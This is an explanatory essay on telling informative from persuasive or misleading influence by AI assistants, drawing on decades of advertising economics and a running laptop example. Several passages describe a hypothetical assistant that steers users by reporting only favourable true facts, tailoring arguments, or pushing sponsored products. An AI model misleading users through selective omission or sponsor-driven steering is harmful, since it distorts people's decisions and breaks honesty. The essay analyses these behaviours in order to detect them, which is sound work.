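# Telling informative influence from persuasive influence by AI assistants

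## What is the difference between informing people and changing what they want?

Many of the questions people ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are about what to choose. An answer can change a person's choice by changing what they believe about the options, or by changing how much they care about the ways the options differ. Economists have argued about this difference since the 1920s, mostly in relation to advertising, and they developed most of the tools for thinking about it.

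A user asks an assistant which of two laptops to buy, the Alder or the Birch. The laptops cost the same, and the user leans towards the Alder because of its battery. The conversation could go in two ways that both end with the user buying the Birch. In one, the assistant corrects the user's belief that the Birch runs for five hours on a charge. It runs for eight, and the five-hour figure is for last year's model. In the other, the assistant doesn't mention the battery. It talks at length about how a laptop is in view all day and how well the Birch is finished, until the user cares more about looks than before.

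A simple model separates the two replies. It treats the value of an option to a person as a sum over the option's features:

value of an option = sum of (weight of each feature × believed level of that feature)

The weight is how much a feature matters to the person, and the believed level is how much of that feature the person thinks the option has. Psychologists use nearly the same sum to describe attitudes. AURA Lab's *Expectancy Value Theory* multiplies the strength of each belief by the value the person places on the attribute, then adds the results for all the beliefs that come to mind.

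In this example, the user starts by giving each hour of battery life a weight of 3 and each point for looks, scored out of ten, a weight of 1.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | 3×7 + 1×4 = 25 | 3×5 + 1×9 = 24 |
| After the correction about the battery | 3×7 + 1×4 = 25 | 3×8 + 1×9 = 33 |
| After the talk about looks | 3×7 + 2×4 = 29 | 3×5 + 2×9 = 33 |

The Birch ends with a score of 33 in both cases, and a shop that recorded only the sale could not tell the two cases apart. But the Alder's score differs, because a weight applies to every laptop on the market. The talk about looks therefore raises the Alder's score too, while the correction changes only the Birch's.

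Informative influence changes a choice by making the person's beliefs about the options more accurate, while persuasive influence does so by altering the weights. Misleading influence makes beliefs less accurate. If the Birch's battery lasts five hours and the assistant leads the user to believe it lasts eight, the arithmetic is the same as for an honest correction, and only checking the battery would show which it was. The assistant can mislead the user without saying anything false, since "up to eight hours" may be true with the screen at its dimmest.

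Changes in weights and changes in beliefs are harder to separate than the table suggests. Suppose the assistant remarks that the user's new clients judge people by their equipment. The user now cares more about looks, but only because of a new belief about clients. If we list "impressing clients" as the feature and treat looks as a means to it, the remark counts as informative, provided the clients really are like that. So whether a change falls under weights or beliefs depends partly on how we draw up the list of features. Attention also complicates the distinction, because the user may leave a feature out of the sum if nobody mentions it. In *Persuasion*, a review of attempts to sway consumers, voters, donors and investors, DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010) sort the theories into belief-based and preference-based ones but acknowledge that framing, salience and attention blur the boundary.

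They keep the distinction anyway because the two kinds of theory have different policy implications. If messages affect only beliefs and the receiver is fully rational, their existence cannot leave the receiver worse off, and more information will often help. No such general result holds for messages that work through emotion or by changing preferences.

The word "persuasion" can mislead anyone reading across fields because its meaning varies. DellaVigna and Gentzkow use it for both informative and uninformative messages. In political psychology, *Toward a Psychology of Framing Effects* distinguishes framing from traditional theories of persuasion, which it describes as dealing with changes of belief. Economists use the term "persuasive advertising" in almost the opposite way, for advertising that changes tastes.

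### Three views of advertising

A person's preferences are how they would rank the options. A demand curve shows how many units buyers would take at each possible price. Price elasticity is how strongly sales respond to price. Demand is elastic if a 1% price rise cuts sales by 3%, and inelastic if it cuts them by only 0.5%, in which case the firm can charge more without losing many customers. Consumer surplus is the most buyers would have been willing to pay minus what they paid. Someone who would have paid $1,000 for the Birch and gets it for $800 has a surplus of $200.

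*The Economic Analysis of Advertising* (Bagwell, 2003) explains why nineteenth-century economists wrote almost nothing about advertising. Their standard model assumed that buyers had fixed preferences and knew all prices and qualities, so buyers had no reason to respond to an advertisement. A theory can explain why real buyers do respond by dropping the assumption of full knowledge, so that advertising can inform them, or the assumption of fixed preferences, so that it can change their tastes. A later group of economists kept preferences fixed without assuming that buyers lack information, by treating advertisements as one of the things people consume.

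Edward Chamberlin, whose 1933 theory of monopolistic competition brought advertising into formal economics, recognized that advertising can both inform people and change what they want. He also saw that these effects could push prices in opposite directions. An advertisement that tells people about prices makes it easier to switch to a cheaper seller, so demand may become more elastic. One that builds attachment to a brand may make demand less elastic. The expense of advertising also raises prices, but the extra sales it brings can lower the cost of each unit. Chamberlin concluded that the net effect on prices could not be determined from theory alone.

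Many economists in the following decades were less even-handed and leaned towards the persuasive view. Dorothea Braithwaite argued in 1928 that advertising changes how people value goods, so that they buy the wrong quantities of goods poorly suited to their needs, at prices that must also cover the advertising. She measured the loss against the demand that existed before the advertising, and economists still dispute that choice. Joan Robinson wrote in 1933 that advertisement plays upon the customer's mind "with studied skill", and that a firm facing too much competition could use it to tie customers to itself. John Kenneth Galbraith went furthest, arguing in books of 1958 and 1967 that modern advertising exists to create wants in a passive public.

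Nicholas Kaldor's 1950 version is the most directly relevant to assistants. He granted that advertisements carry information, but noted that it comes from an interested party, and he judged most advertising to be persuasive. That conclusion does not strictly follow from the seller's interest. A seller who badly wants the sale may still tell the truth about the product's battery, and if that truth changes the buyer's mind, the influence is informative whatever the motive. An interest in the outcome is a good reason to check a claim, but it does not show whether the claim changed the buyer's beliefs or wants.

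The informative view took hold in the 1960s, largely among Chicago School economists. In 1961, George Stigler argued that the same good sells at different prices in different shops because finding out prices takes effort, which advertising reduces. Phillip Nelson then distinguished search goods, whose quality buyers can judge before purchase, from experience goods, whose quality they can judge only through use. A laptop has qualities of both kinds. Buyers can see its finish in the shop, but they learn how the battery holds up after two years only by owning it. Advertisements can state the searchable qualities directly. For experience goods, Nelson argued that buyers may learn something even from an advertisement without factual content, because of what it implies about the firm that pays for it.

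Both camps looked for evidence in industry statistics. Lester Telser compared 42 consumer-goods industries in 1964 and found only a weak relation between heavy advertising and domination by a few firms. In food, soap and cosmetics, market shares shifted more where advertising was heavier, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that advertising locks customers in. William Comanor and Thomas Wilson studied 41 industries a few years later and found higher profits where firms spent more of their revenue on advertising, as the persuasive view would predict. But Bagwell points out that the causation could run the other way, since firms with high margins gain more from each extra sale and so have more reason to advertise. Profits and market shares are also only indirect evidence about buyers' beliefs or weights, because an industry could show either pattern for reasons that have little to do with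 how its advertisements affect buyers.

The complementary view came last, in 1977, when Stigler and Gary Becker proposed that people use market goods to produce the things they actually want, such as prestige, and that advertising is one of the inputs. In the simplest version, the amount of prestige is Z = g(A) × X, where X is the quantity of the product, A is the amount of advertising for it, and g is a function that rises with A. More advertising increases the prestige a person gets from the same laptop without changing their taste for prestige.

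The laptop sum can include this case. Suppose the user has always given prestige a weight of 3, and neither laptop has any prestige at first. A campaign then raises the Birch's prestige from 0 to 3. Its score again rises from 24 to 33, but the campaign hasn't changed any of the user's weights or corrected a mistaken belief.

Becker and Kevin Murphy gave a related account in 1993, in which advertising is itself something people enjoy or dislike. An advertisement can be a nuisance and still make the product more appealing, which is why television advertisers bundle their spots with free programmes that compensate viewers for the nuisance. On this account a monopolist may even advertise too little, because it cannot collect the whole benefit that its customers get from the advertising. Bagwell finds the approach useful but notes that its predictions depend on assumptions about household processes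 that nobody observes. The approach also assumes that people choose whether to take in advertising, but they have no such choice about a poster on a passing bus.

Economists disagree about where the complementary view belongs. Bagwell separates it from the persuasive view because it holds that tastes do not change. DellaVigna and Gentzkow class Braithwaite, Stigler and Becker, and Becker and Murphy together as preference-based, because in all three accounts a message can change behaviour without changing beliefs. DellaVigna and Gentzkow admit that this stretches the term.

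After reviewing several decades of such studies, Bagwell concluded that "no single view of advertising is valid in all settings". Knowing that something is an advertisement does not tell us how it works, so we have to examine particular markets and messages to find out. The same will hold for assistants, which also differ from advertisements in ways that matter to the model.

### How an assistant differs from an advertisement

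Unlike a poster, an assistant can ask what the laptop is for. If it asks whether the user minds how the machine looks in meetings, and the user says yes, the user may already have cared about this, or the question may have made them care. The user may not know which. Advertising is also becoming more conversational. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, from September 2026, describes a test of "Sponsored Agents", in which someone who clicks an ad in ChatGPT can start a conversation with an agent that a business sponsors.

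An assistant can also tailor its arguments to the user, but the evidence on whether this makes it more persuasive is mixed. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), tailoring arguments to the user's circumstances strengthened the assistant's influence without adding any new evidence. Participants noticed the tailoring, but their rankings of the options still moved towards the assistant's. This could mean that they changed how much weight they gave to different considerations, or that they thought more about facts they already had. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan and Situmeang, 2026), where assistants argued against expert recommendations on everyday tasks, the most persuasive assistant was a neutral one that did no tailoring.

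People ask an assistant for advice, whereas most advertisements arrive uninvited. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) notes that people often use ChatGPT while comparing options or working towards a decision. Someone doing this wants their wrong beliefs corrected. They may also want help working out what matters to them, so a change in how much weight they give to different considerations during the conversation is not necessarily against their will.

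Finally, an advertisement always has a sponsor, a party that gains if the user chooses a particular option, but an assistant may have none. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, surveyed the companies' public documents as of May 2026. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot showed ads below their answers, and Google could place them above, below or, in some markets, within its AI Overviews. Perplexity said advertisers could not pay to appear among its product listings. Anthropic said Claude would carry no ads and that advertisers would not influence its responses. OpenAI also says ads do not affect ChatGPT's answers. By August 2026, it had extended ads to Britain, Japan, Brazil and several other countries.

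An assistant without a sponsor can still shift the weights users give to different qualities. If it praises good design in every answer because of a habit from training, its users may come to care more about design, and that influence is persuasive even though nobody paid for it. Sponsorship matters because it supplies a motive and a direction. Qiu and Mei rank commercial influence in four tiers: mentioning a product, framing the information, steering the user's next action, and shaping preferences over many conversations. Only the last plainly concerns weights, and they find little direct evidence of it so far in commercial products.

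They measure commercial influence by how much an intervention raises the chance that the assistant recommends a product or the user selects it. The effects can be large. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) found that people chose sponsored books 61.2% of the time when a chatbot promoted them, against 22.4% with ordinary search placement. But such figures measure the size of an influence, not whether it informs people or changes what they want. Both replies about the laptop move the user from the Alder to the Birch, so they would get the same score.

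## Can the content of a message show which it does?

The obvious way to tell the two laptop replies apart is by their content. One states a fact about the battery and the other is mostly praise, so perhaps factual messages inform people and emotional ones change what they want. Marketing researchers have sorted advertisements on roughly this basis since the 1970s.

### Counting facts

A former head of consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission said that essentially non-informative advertising "may raise questions as to" its "fundamental fairness". Resnik and Stern (1977) quoted him in *An Analysis of Information Content in Television Advertising* and set out to measure how much television advertising was of that kind. They counted an advertisement as informative if it contained at least one of 14 types of information, or cues: price, quality, performance, components, availability,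 special offers, taste, nutrition, packaging, guarantees, safety, independent research, company research and new ideas. About half of their sample of American network advertisements from 1975 met this standard, according to Wang and Praet in *Informativeness of Chinese Television Advertising for Automobiles*. A 1981 study using the same list found that 86% of magazine advertisements did.

A commercial needed only one of the 14 cues to count as informative, and half still had none. Stern and Resnik's replication, *Information Content in Television Advertising* (1991), found no significant change in the overall share of informative commercials. But *Information Content in Magazine, Television and Web Advertising* (Choi, Rifon and colleagues, 2006) applied the list to 354 television advertisements from June 1999, and 92% passed. Part of the rise may come from disclaimers, which appeared in 46%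 of the television advertisements and could contain cues. The coders noted that the disclaimers were hard to read at normal speed because the type was small and the text disappeared quickly. An advertisement can therefore pass because of information that hardly any viewer takes in.

The coders also agreed least about performance, the most common cue, which appeared in about half of the advertisements that Choi and colleagues sampled across all media. Its reliability score was 71%, compared with an average of 92%.

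The list does not separate the two laptop replies. Its quality cue covers workmanship and materials, so a reply about looks counts as informative if it mentions the Birch's aluminium lid. The correction about the battery also counts as informative, under performance. A false claim about the battery would count too, because the coders record what kind of claim an advertisement makes without checking whether it is true.

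### What an empty advertisement can reveal

Some advertisements have no cues, only a tune and a brand name. Bagwell sets out Nelson's three reasons for thinking that even these can inform buyers of experience goods.

One is that efficient firms gain most from extra sales. Suppose two firms each sell a laptop for $800, but one spends $500 to make it and the other spends $700. A campaign costs $1 million and would bring either firm 5,000 extra sales. The efficient firm would earn $1.5 million from those sales, while the other would earn $0.5 million and lose money on the campaign. A buyer who sees the campaign can infer that the firm probably has low costs. Nelson expected such firms to compete for customers with low prices and good quality as well, so the campaign is a sign of a good deal.

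Firms also aim their advertising at the people most likely to value the product. If a firm advertises a laptop in a magazine for photographers, a photographer has some reason to think it suits photographers, whatever the advertisement says. Nelson's remaining reason is repeat business. An advertisement reminds past buyers of their experience with a brand, which is worth more to a firm whose buyers were satisfied. New customers can then take the advertising as a sign of quality.

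Nelson did not think buyers had to understand any of this. If people respond to advertising, the firms with the best offers gain most from it and advertise most, so responding is a good habit. This kind of influence is hard to classify as informing or persuading, because someone who buys the most advertised brand out of habit may get a better laptop without having learned anything about it.

In 1978, Richard Schmalensee pointed out a weakness in the argument about efficient firms. Good products often cost more to make. If the $700 laptop costs more to make because it has better hinges, and buyers can't see the difference in the shop, the maker of the worse laptop gains most from the campaign. Bagwell models a single seller trying to convince buyers that a new product is good. If quality is expensive to produce, the seller does best by charging a high price and advertising less than it would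 if buyers already knew the quality. It loses some sales, but each lost sale costs it less than it would cost a seller whose product is cheaper to make, so that seller has less reason to copy the strategy. Heavy advertising at a low price is the better signal only when the good product is the cheaper one to make.

The evidence that advertising correlates with quality is mixed. Richard Caves and David Greene compared advertising budgets with Consumer Reports ratings in 196 product categories and generally found no correlation, except a positive one for innovative goods. A study of 178 brands of running shoes found that the correlation became much stronger after a magazine published its ratings. Gerard Tellis and Claes Fornell found a positive correlation across 749 consumer businesses, especially for mature products, but the firms had rated their own quality. Bagwell suggests that much of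 this can be explained simply by firms with good products having good facts to advertise. The running-shoe result fits that explanation well, since a high rating gives a firm something specific to say. It gives less support to the idea that buyers learn from the mere fact that a firm advertises.

Nelson's first argument applies poorly to an assistant's praise. A campaign is evidence about a firm because the firm has to pay for it, whereas an assistant can call any laptop beautiful without spending anything. The argument about matching applies better. "Get the Birch" is useful information, even without a reason, if the assistant recommends the Birch only to people it suits, but useless if the assistant recommends it to everyone. A single conversation doesn't show which rule the assistant follows.

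### Steering with true statements

The same difficulty arises when every statement is true. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives an example with a prosecutor and a judge. "Bayesian" means that the judge revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, and "persuasion" means influencing those beliefs, not her tastes.

The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and she considers both kinds of mistake equally bad. She therefore convicts if the chance of guilt is at least 50%. At exactly 50% she is indifferent, but in the model she convicts. The prosecutor always wants a conviction. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for example which forensic tests to order and whom to subpoena, but the law requires him to report the full outcome honestly.

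Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. Without an investigation the judge acquits everyone, and with one that always reveals the truth she convicts 30. The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and also for three in seven of the innocent ones:

| | Evidence points to guilt | Evidence points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
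| 70 innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |

When the evidence points to guilt, the chance of guilt is 30 out of 60, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts all 60 defendants, even though she knows that only 30 of the 100 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

Her beliefs still have to average 30%. Her estimate of guilt rises to 50% in 60% of cases and falls to zero in the other 40%, and 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%. The prosecutor cannot change the average, but he can choose how the estimates spread around it. A fall to zero does not hurt him, because the judge would have acquitted anyway, and a rise beyond 50% would not help him, because she already convicts at 50%. More generally, Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender can gain this way if the receiver would not otherwise do what the sender wants and small changes in her belief would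 not change her action.

In the model, the prosecutor cannot change the judge's payoffs, so the judge values a just verdict as much after the investigation as before it. The investigation makes her beliefs more accurate on average, reducing the mean squared gap between her estimate and the truth from 0.21 to 0.15. But it doesn't make her verdicts correct more often. She would be right in 70 cases out of 100 if she acquitted everyone, and with the investigation she is also right in 70, convicting 30 guilty people and acquitting 40 innocent ones. It also misleads her about the 30 innocent people she convicts, raising her estimate of their probability of guilt from 30% to 50%.

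The prosecutor's method depends on knowing how likely guilt is to begin with. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) assumes that the judge knows this probability but not that the prosecutor does, and still identifies optimal strategies when there are only two possible states, such as guilt and innocence.

An assistant that chooses which facts to mention has more freedom than this prosecutor. The prosecutor commits to an investigation before seeing the result and cannot hide what it turns up, and the judge knows how he designed it. An assistant may know all the facts before it decides which to mention, and the user usually doesn't know how it decides. Suppose reviewers have compared the Alder and the Birch in ten tests, and the Birch won four. An assistant that favours the Birch describes only those four tests, and describes them accurately. A user who takes them for a fair sample will conclude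 that the Birch is the better machine, although one who knew that the assistant reports only the Birch's wins could guess that the other tests went badly.

This user's weights haven't changed, so the influence is misleading, not persuasive. Unlike the judge, the user can end up worse off than with no advice. Someone reading the conversation would find four true and relevant facts, but the problem is in the other six tests, which don't appear in it.

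### When beliefs get worse

A famous mid-twentieth-century cigarette advertisement reported that, in surveys of 113,597 doctors, Camel was the brand they most often said they smoked. Glaeser and Ujhelyi (2009), in *Regulating Misinformation*, observe that this may have been accurate but gave the misleading impression that cigarettes were medically attractive. The advertisement would count as informative on Resnik and Stern's list because it presents research comparing the product with its competitors.

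Such advertising harms buyers. In Glaeser and Ujhelyi's model, a few firms sell a product whose harm to health buyers underestimate. Glaeser and Ujhelyi count the true harm when they measure consumer surplus, and by that measure a bigger underestimate always leaves buyers worse off. Buyers pay more, and some would not have bought at that price if they had known the truth. The effect on buyers and firms taken together is less clear.

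This is because when only a few firms compete, they restrict output to keep prices up. The price deters some people who would benefit from the product even after allowing for its health cost. If buyers underestimate that cost, some of these people buy it. Suppose there are two firms with no production costs, and the product's true value to buyers, net of the health cost, starts at $12 and falls by $1 with each additional unit. At a price of $4, well-informed buyers would buy 8 units. The table shows what happens as buyers underestimate the health cost by more.

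| Error about health cost | Price | Units sold | Consumer surplus | Profits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $4 | 8 | $32 | $32 | $64 |
| $3 | $5 | 10 | $20 | $50 | $70 |
| $6 | $6 | 12 | $0 | $72 | $72 |
| $9 | $7 | 14 | −$28 | $98 | $70 |

An error of $6 eliminates the buyers' entire gain, but profits rise by more than the buyers lose. With a larger error, the product goes to people it harms more than it helps, and the sum of buyers' gains and profits falls. The figures exclude the cost of advertising.

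When firms pay to create the error, the outcome depends on the number of firms. In the model, a health claim for one brand helps all brands, as an advertisement about doctors who smoke might help cigarettes in general. A monopolist gets the whole benefit and always produces too much misinformation. With several firms, each one ignores the benefit to its rivals, and the total amount of misinformation can be too high or too low.

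Glaeser and Ujhelyi do not claim that people smoke too few cigarettes. Their result depends on counting a dollar of profit as equal to a dollar lost by a smoker, which many people would reject. It also assumes that the product harms everyone equally; if some people are more vulnerable, misinformation can lead them to buy it. Someone who cares only about a product's users can ignore the gain in profits. But a regulator who counts both profits and users' losses cannot conclude that a message caused a net loss just because it misled people.

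### When the platform knows what looks good

The cigarette companies broadcast the same claims to everyone, but an online platform can learn which products appeal to which people. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) examines when this helps users and when it harms them.

In their model, a platform offers a user one product at a time. Each product is either good or bad. Someone who uses a bad product will eventually run into its faults, but some bad products are "glossy", meaning their faults stay hidden for a while. Their example is mobile games that attract players with sophisticated graphics and easy early wins, then earn money from purchases inside the game. Before the platform has much data, neither side knows which products are glossy, and the platform offers whichever product the user thinks most likely to be good. With data from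 similar users, it can identify the glossy ones. The user doesn't realise that the platform can do this, and so learns nothing from its choice of what to offer.

Knowing that a product is glossy gives the platform reasons both to avoid it and to promote it. The product is bad, and once the gloss wears off the user will find out and stop paying for it. Until then, every day without a problem makes the user more confident in the product, and the platform can charge more. If gloss fades quickly, the platform earns more by steering users towards other products, and the data benefits both the platform and its users. If gloss lasts, the platform earns more by promoting glossy products, and the data still raises its profits but leaves users worse off than if the platform had no data.

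A simple example shows how a careful user can be fooled. Suppose 50 of 100 products are good and 50 are bad, and 10 of the bad ones are glossy. In the extreme case where gloss never fades, long use exposes the 40 ordinary bad products and leaves 60 that have caused no trouble, 50 of which are good. A user who has had no trouble with a product therefore puts the chance that it is good at 50 in 60, or 83%. That would be correct for a product picked at random, but the platform chose this product because it knew the product was one of the 10 glossy bad ones.

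More products can make this worse. Acemoglu and colleagues show that adding a product lowers the user's expected welfare if gloss lasts, there are already enough products, and the user starts with similar beliefs about all of them. This is because the platform gets another chance to find a glossy product. If users understood what the platform knew, they could treat any unexpected offer as a warning, and in one equilibrium of the model this stops the platform from using its information at all. Bergemann and Bonatti (2024) reach a more favourable result in *Data, Competition, and Digital Platforms*, where the platform tells consumers how well products match their tastes. In their model, the most profitable use of data also matches products to people efficiently, although the platform uses its information to strengthen its bargaining position.

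Users in the model want good products throughout, and all the harm from the platform's manipulation comes from mistaken beliefs. By the same logic, the riskiest advice from an assistant with a sponsor would be about products whose faults take years to appear, such as pension funds, because users would have little chance to correct their beliefs.

### What a transcript can establish

Besides counting cues, readers of transcripts can check each claim against the facts, as researchers at Dartmouth College and the University of Wisconsin–Madison did with American television drug commercials. Inside Science's *Study Finds Most Drug Commercials Misleading* (2013) reports that they faulted 60% of prescription drug advertisements and 80% of over-the-counter ones. If readers also have the ten laptop tests, they can see which ones the assistant left out. With many transcripts, they can estimate the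 assistant's rule, for instance by checking whether it mentions battery life only when the sponsored laptop has the better battery. Transcripts also record sales tactics such as playing down a product's faults. All of this helps identify misleading influence, provided the readers know more about the products than the user did.

Persuasive influence is harder to identify from a message's content, because the same statement can inform one person and change how much weight another gives to a feature. Suppose the assistant correctly says that the Birch's lid is a single piece of aluminium. A user who thought it was plastic learns something about the Birch. Another user already knew this, but reading it makes them care more about how a laptop looks. Both then buy the Birch. A political message with many facts raises the same problem, since the number of facts doesn't show whether readers learned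 them or came to care more about the issue.

Sometimes users say what changed their minds. If a user says "I thought it only ran for five hours", that is good evidence that the correction mattered. But most users don't explain, and those who do may be wrong about the cause. How much users would now pay for other good-looking laptops may be better evidence, since a change in how much they value looks would affect that too.

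## Can people's choices show whether they learned something or came to want something else?

How much a user would now pay for other good-looking laptops could show whether praise for the Birch has changed their tastes. But a shop can seldom infer that amount from its records, because most people buy only one laptop.

What the user would pay for the Birch itself also doesn't show whether the user learned something or came to want something else. Suppose a shop works out that the Birch's battery is worth 24 points to the user. The user may believe that the battery lasts eight hours and give each hour a weight of 3, or believe that it lasts five hours and give each hour a weight of 4.8. *Learning Models*, a survey of methods for studying how buyers learn about brands, describes the same difficulty even for buyers who know everything about the brands. From their choices, an analyst can work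 out only the weight on quality multiplied by each brand's quality, and has to fix the scale of one of the two by assumption.

Any test based on choices therefore needs a further assumption about how people who have learned something act differently from people whose tastes have changed, and economists have tried several such assumptions.

### Do people agree more or disagree more about the product's value?

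In 2006, Justin Johnson and David Myatt distinguished "hype", which makes everyone keener on a product, from "real information", which lets people find out whether the product suits them. In their theory, hype shifts the whole demand curve, whereas real information rotates it, as Anand and Shachar (2011) explain in *Advertising, the matchmaker*.

Suppose 100 people have heard of a new chilli sauce and each expects a jar to be worth $5 to them. A campaign of pure hype raises the expected value to $6 for everyone. If a campaign instead tells them how hot the sauce is, the expected value rises to $8 for the half who like very hot food and falls to $2 for the other half. The table shows how many jars the seller would sell at different prices.

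| Price | Before any campaign | After hype | After information |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| $4.00 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| $5.50 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| $7.00 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

At $4, the information halves sales, but at $7 it produces sales where there were none. Whether the seller gains from informing customers depends on what the sauce costs to make. If it costs nothing, the most the seller can earn is $500 without a campaign, $600 after hype and $400 after information. If each jar costs $5, those figures become zero, $100 and $150. A seller with high costs needs customers who will pay a lot, so it has more reason to help them find out that they would like the sauce.

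The information leaves the average valuation at $5, much as the judge's estimates of guilt had to average 30% in the courtroom example. The test is based on this fact. If people's expectations were right on average, honest news about who will like the product can raise some valuations and lower others, but it cannot raise them all.

But expectations are often wrong on average. Many people may think the Birch runs for five hours because they saw the figure for last year's model. Telling them truthfully that it runs for eight raises what each of them would pay, so the demand curve shifts just as it would after hype or a false claim of eight hours. Honest information can even bring valuations together. Suppose half the buyers think the battery lasts five hours, the other half think eleven, and all give each hour a weight of 3. The battery is then worth 15 points to the first half and 33 to the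 second. Once they all learn that it lasts eight hours, it is worth 24 to everyone.

Persuasion can also make people's valuations more spread out. A campaign that presents the Birch as the laptop for ambitious executives may attract some people and put others off without teaching them anything about the machine. The shape of demand is therefore most useful as evidence when people already have a fair idea of a product's general quality and mainly don't know whether it suits them.

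Researchers could apply the test to an assistant by offering the product it recommended at randomly chosen prices, both to people who had discussed the product with the assistant and to people who had not. If the conversations helped people find out whether the product suited them, the conversations should raise sales at high prices and reduce them at low ones.

Unlike a poster, an assistant can choose whom to inform. Suppose it asks each of the 100 people whether they like very hot food, and mentions the heat only to those who do. Those people, half of the 100, now value the sauce at $8. The others still expect it to be worth $5, although they will value it at only $2 once they try it. Sales rise at prices between $5 and $8 and don't fall at any price. This looks more like hype than information, but nobody's tastes have changed and the assistant has said nothing false. Researchers would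 have a reason to look into what the assistant left out, but they couldn't conclude from the demand curve that the omission was the cause.

### Do people who already know the product respond?

Someone who has eaten a yogurt twenty times doesn't need a commercial to learn what it tastes like. *Empirically Distinguishing Informative and Prestige Effects of Advertising* (Ackerberg, 2001) uses this fact to build a test for experience goods, which are products people have to try before they can judge them. Advertisements that give product information should mainly affect people who have never tried the brand, while those that create prestige or a pleasant image should affect experienced buyers as well.

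He applied the test to Yoplait 150, a yogurt that was new to American shops in the late 1980s. Adamopoulos (2011), in slides of the same title for a doctoral course at New York University, sets out the data and estimates. The data cover the purchases of 2,000 households in two areas from 1986 to 1988, along with weekly prices and the television commercials each household was exposed to. Because the brand was new, no household had tried it at the start. Yogurt also has a short shelf life, so people can't stock up when it is cheap and then ignore the commercials for a month.

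Ackerberg estimated how exposure to commercials affected the chance of buying the yogurt on each shopping trip. Higher numbers in the table mean a stronger effect. The figures in brackets are standard errors, which measure how far an estimate is likely to be off by chance. The true value usually lies within about two standard errors of the estimate.

| | Never tried the brand | Had tried the brand | Difference |
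|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 2.04 (0.72) | 0.90 (0.64) | 1.14 |
| Model in which households differ in their liking for the brand | 2.31 (0.78) | 0.43 (1.21) | 1.87 |

The larger model is included because households don't gain experience at random. Those that like the brand most tend to buy it first and so become experienced sooner, which could make the two groups respond differently for reasons unrelated to what they know.

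Ackerberg concluded that the commercials worked mainly by informing people. They clearly affected newcomers, since both estimates for that group are nearly three standard errors above zero. One extra 30-second commercial a week had about the same effect on an average newcomer as a 10-cent price cut. Across all buyers, 10% more advertising raised demand by roughly 1.5%.

The estimate for experienced buyers is much less certain. In the larger model, its 95% range is about −1.9 to 2.8, which includes both zero (no effect of the commercials on people who knew the yogurt) and 2.31, the estimate for newcomers. The slides don't include a standard error for the difference between the groups. If the errors in the two estimates were independent, the difference of 1.87 would be only 1.3 standard errors from zero, and researchers usually want at least two. So the results fit the informative view well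 but don't rule out a sizeable effect of image.

The effect of advertising shrank as households made more purchases, which is some further evidence that it mainly informed people. Ackerberg (2003), in *Advertising, learning, and consumer choice in experience good markets*, modeled this gradual learning and also found that informing people was the main effect. He then used the model to estimate the value of the information.

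In models of this kind, as *Learning Models* describes them, both advertisements and tubs of yogurt are noisy signals of quality. People combine the signals in proportion to their precision, which is one divided by the variance of the noise. The influence of one more advertisement is

share of the gap closed = precision of the advertisement ÷ (precision of what the person already knows + precision of the advertisement)

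where the gap is between what the person believed and what the advertisement suggests. Suppose a household starts with a vague impression whose precision is 1, each tub it eats adds 1, and a commercial has a precision of 0.25. Before the household has tried the yogurt, a commercial closes 0.25 ÷ 1.25, or 20%, of the gap. After four tubs it closes 0.25 ÷ 5.25, or about 5%. An effect of prestige would not shrink in this way, because it adds directly to the pleasure of eating the yogurt.

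The conclusion depends on that last assumption. But image may matter most to people who know nothing else about the product. A commercial showing slim, cheerful people could get someone to try Yoplait 150, and the taste could then decide whether they buy it again. The purchase records would look much the same as if the commercial had been informative. *Learning Models* says plainly that patterns in the data can make a model more or less plausible but never prove it right.

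In *Information Content of Advertising*, Anderson, Ciliberto and Liaukonyte (2012) criticise tests like Ackerberg's for using records of exposure or spending without looking at what the advertisements contained. Ackerberg's estimates would have been the same if the Yoplait commercials had contained only music, as long as the same households saw them and bought the same yogurt. Anderson and colleagues instead count the information cues in painkiller advertisements and treat the remaining airtime as persuasion, but this method has the same difficulties as other lists of cues.

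A lie would also pass Ackerberg's test, because a false claim in a commercial that a yogurt is creamy will fool only people who haven't eaten it. The test can detect an effect on beliefs, but someone still has to taste the yogurt to find out whether those beliefs became more or less accurate.

The closest equivalent for an assistant would be to recommend the Birch both to people who have owned one for a year and to people who have never used one. The correction about the battery should have little effect on the owners, who already know how long theirs lasts. The talk about looks might affect both groups, although after a year the owners may have made up their minds about that too.

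Both groups would have to get the same message. If an assistant learns that a user already owns a Birch, it may talk about something other than the battery, and the groups may then respond differently because they heard different things. The test would also be hard to run on products that people rarely buy twice, such as pension funds.

### Does the message turn some people away?

The information about the chilli sauce put off half the people who heard it. Anand and Shachar looked for this kind of effect in the previews that American television networks show of their own programmes. In their example, men like action dramas and dislike romantic ones, while women have the opposite tastes. If previews inform people, a man who sees several previews for a romantic drama should become less likely to watch it, and a woman should become more likely to. For an action drama, it should be the other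 way round. Anand and Shachar call this property "consumption-deterrence". If previews only made programmes more appealing, they would not put off the people whom the programmes suit least.

To test this, Anand and Shachar obtained records of what 1,675 people watched on the four national networks over five evenings in November 1995. They also taped all the networks' shows that week and noted when each preview ran. For instance, ABC ran a preview at 9:10 on Monday evening for that Friday's edition of its news magazine *20/20*, so anyone watching ABC then counted as having seen it. Television suits this kind of study because all the shows are free, whereas in a supermarket some shoppers have coupons that researchers don't know about.

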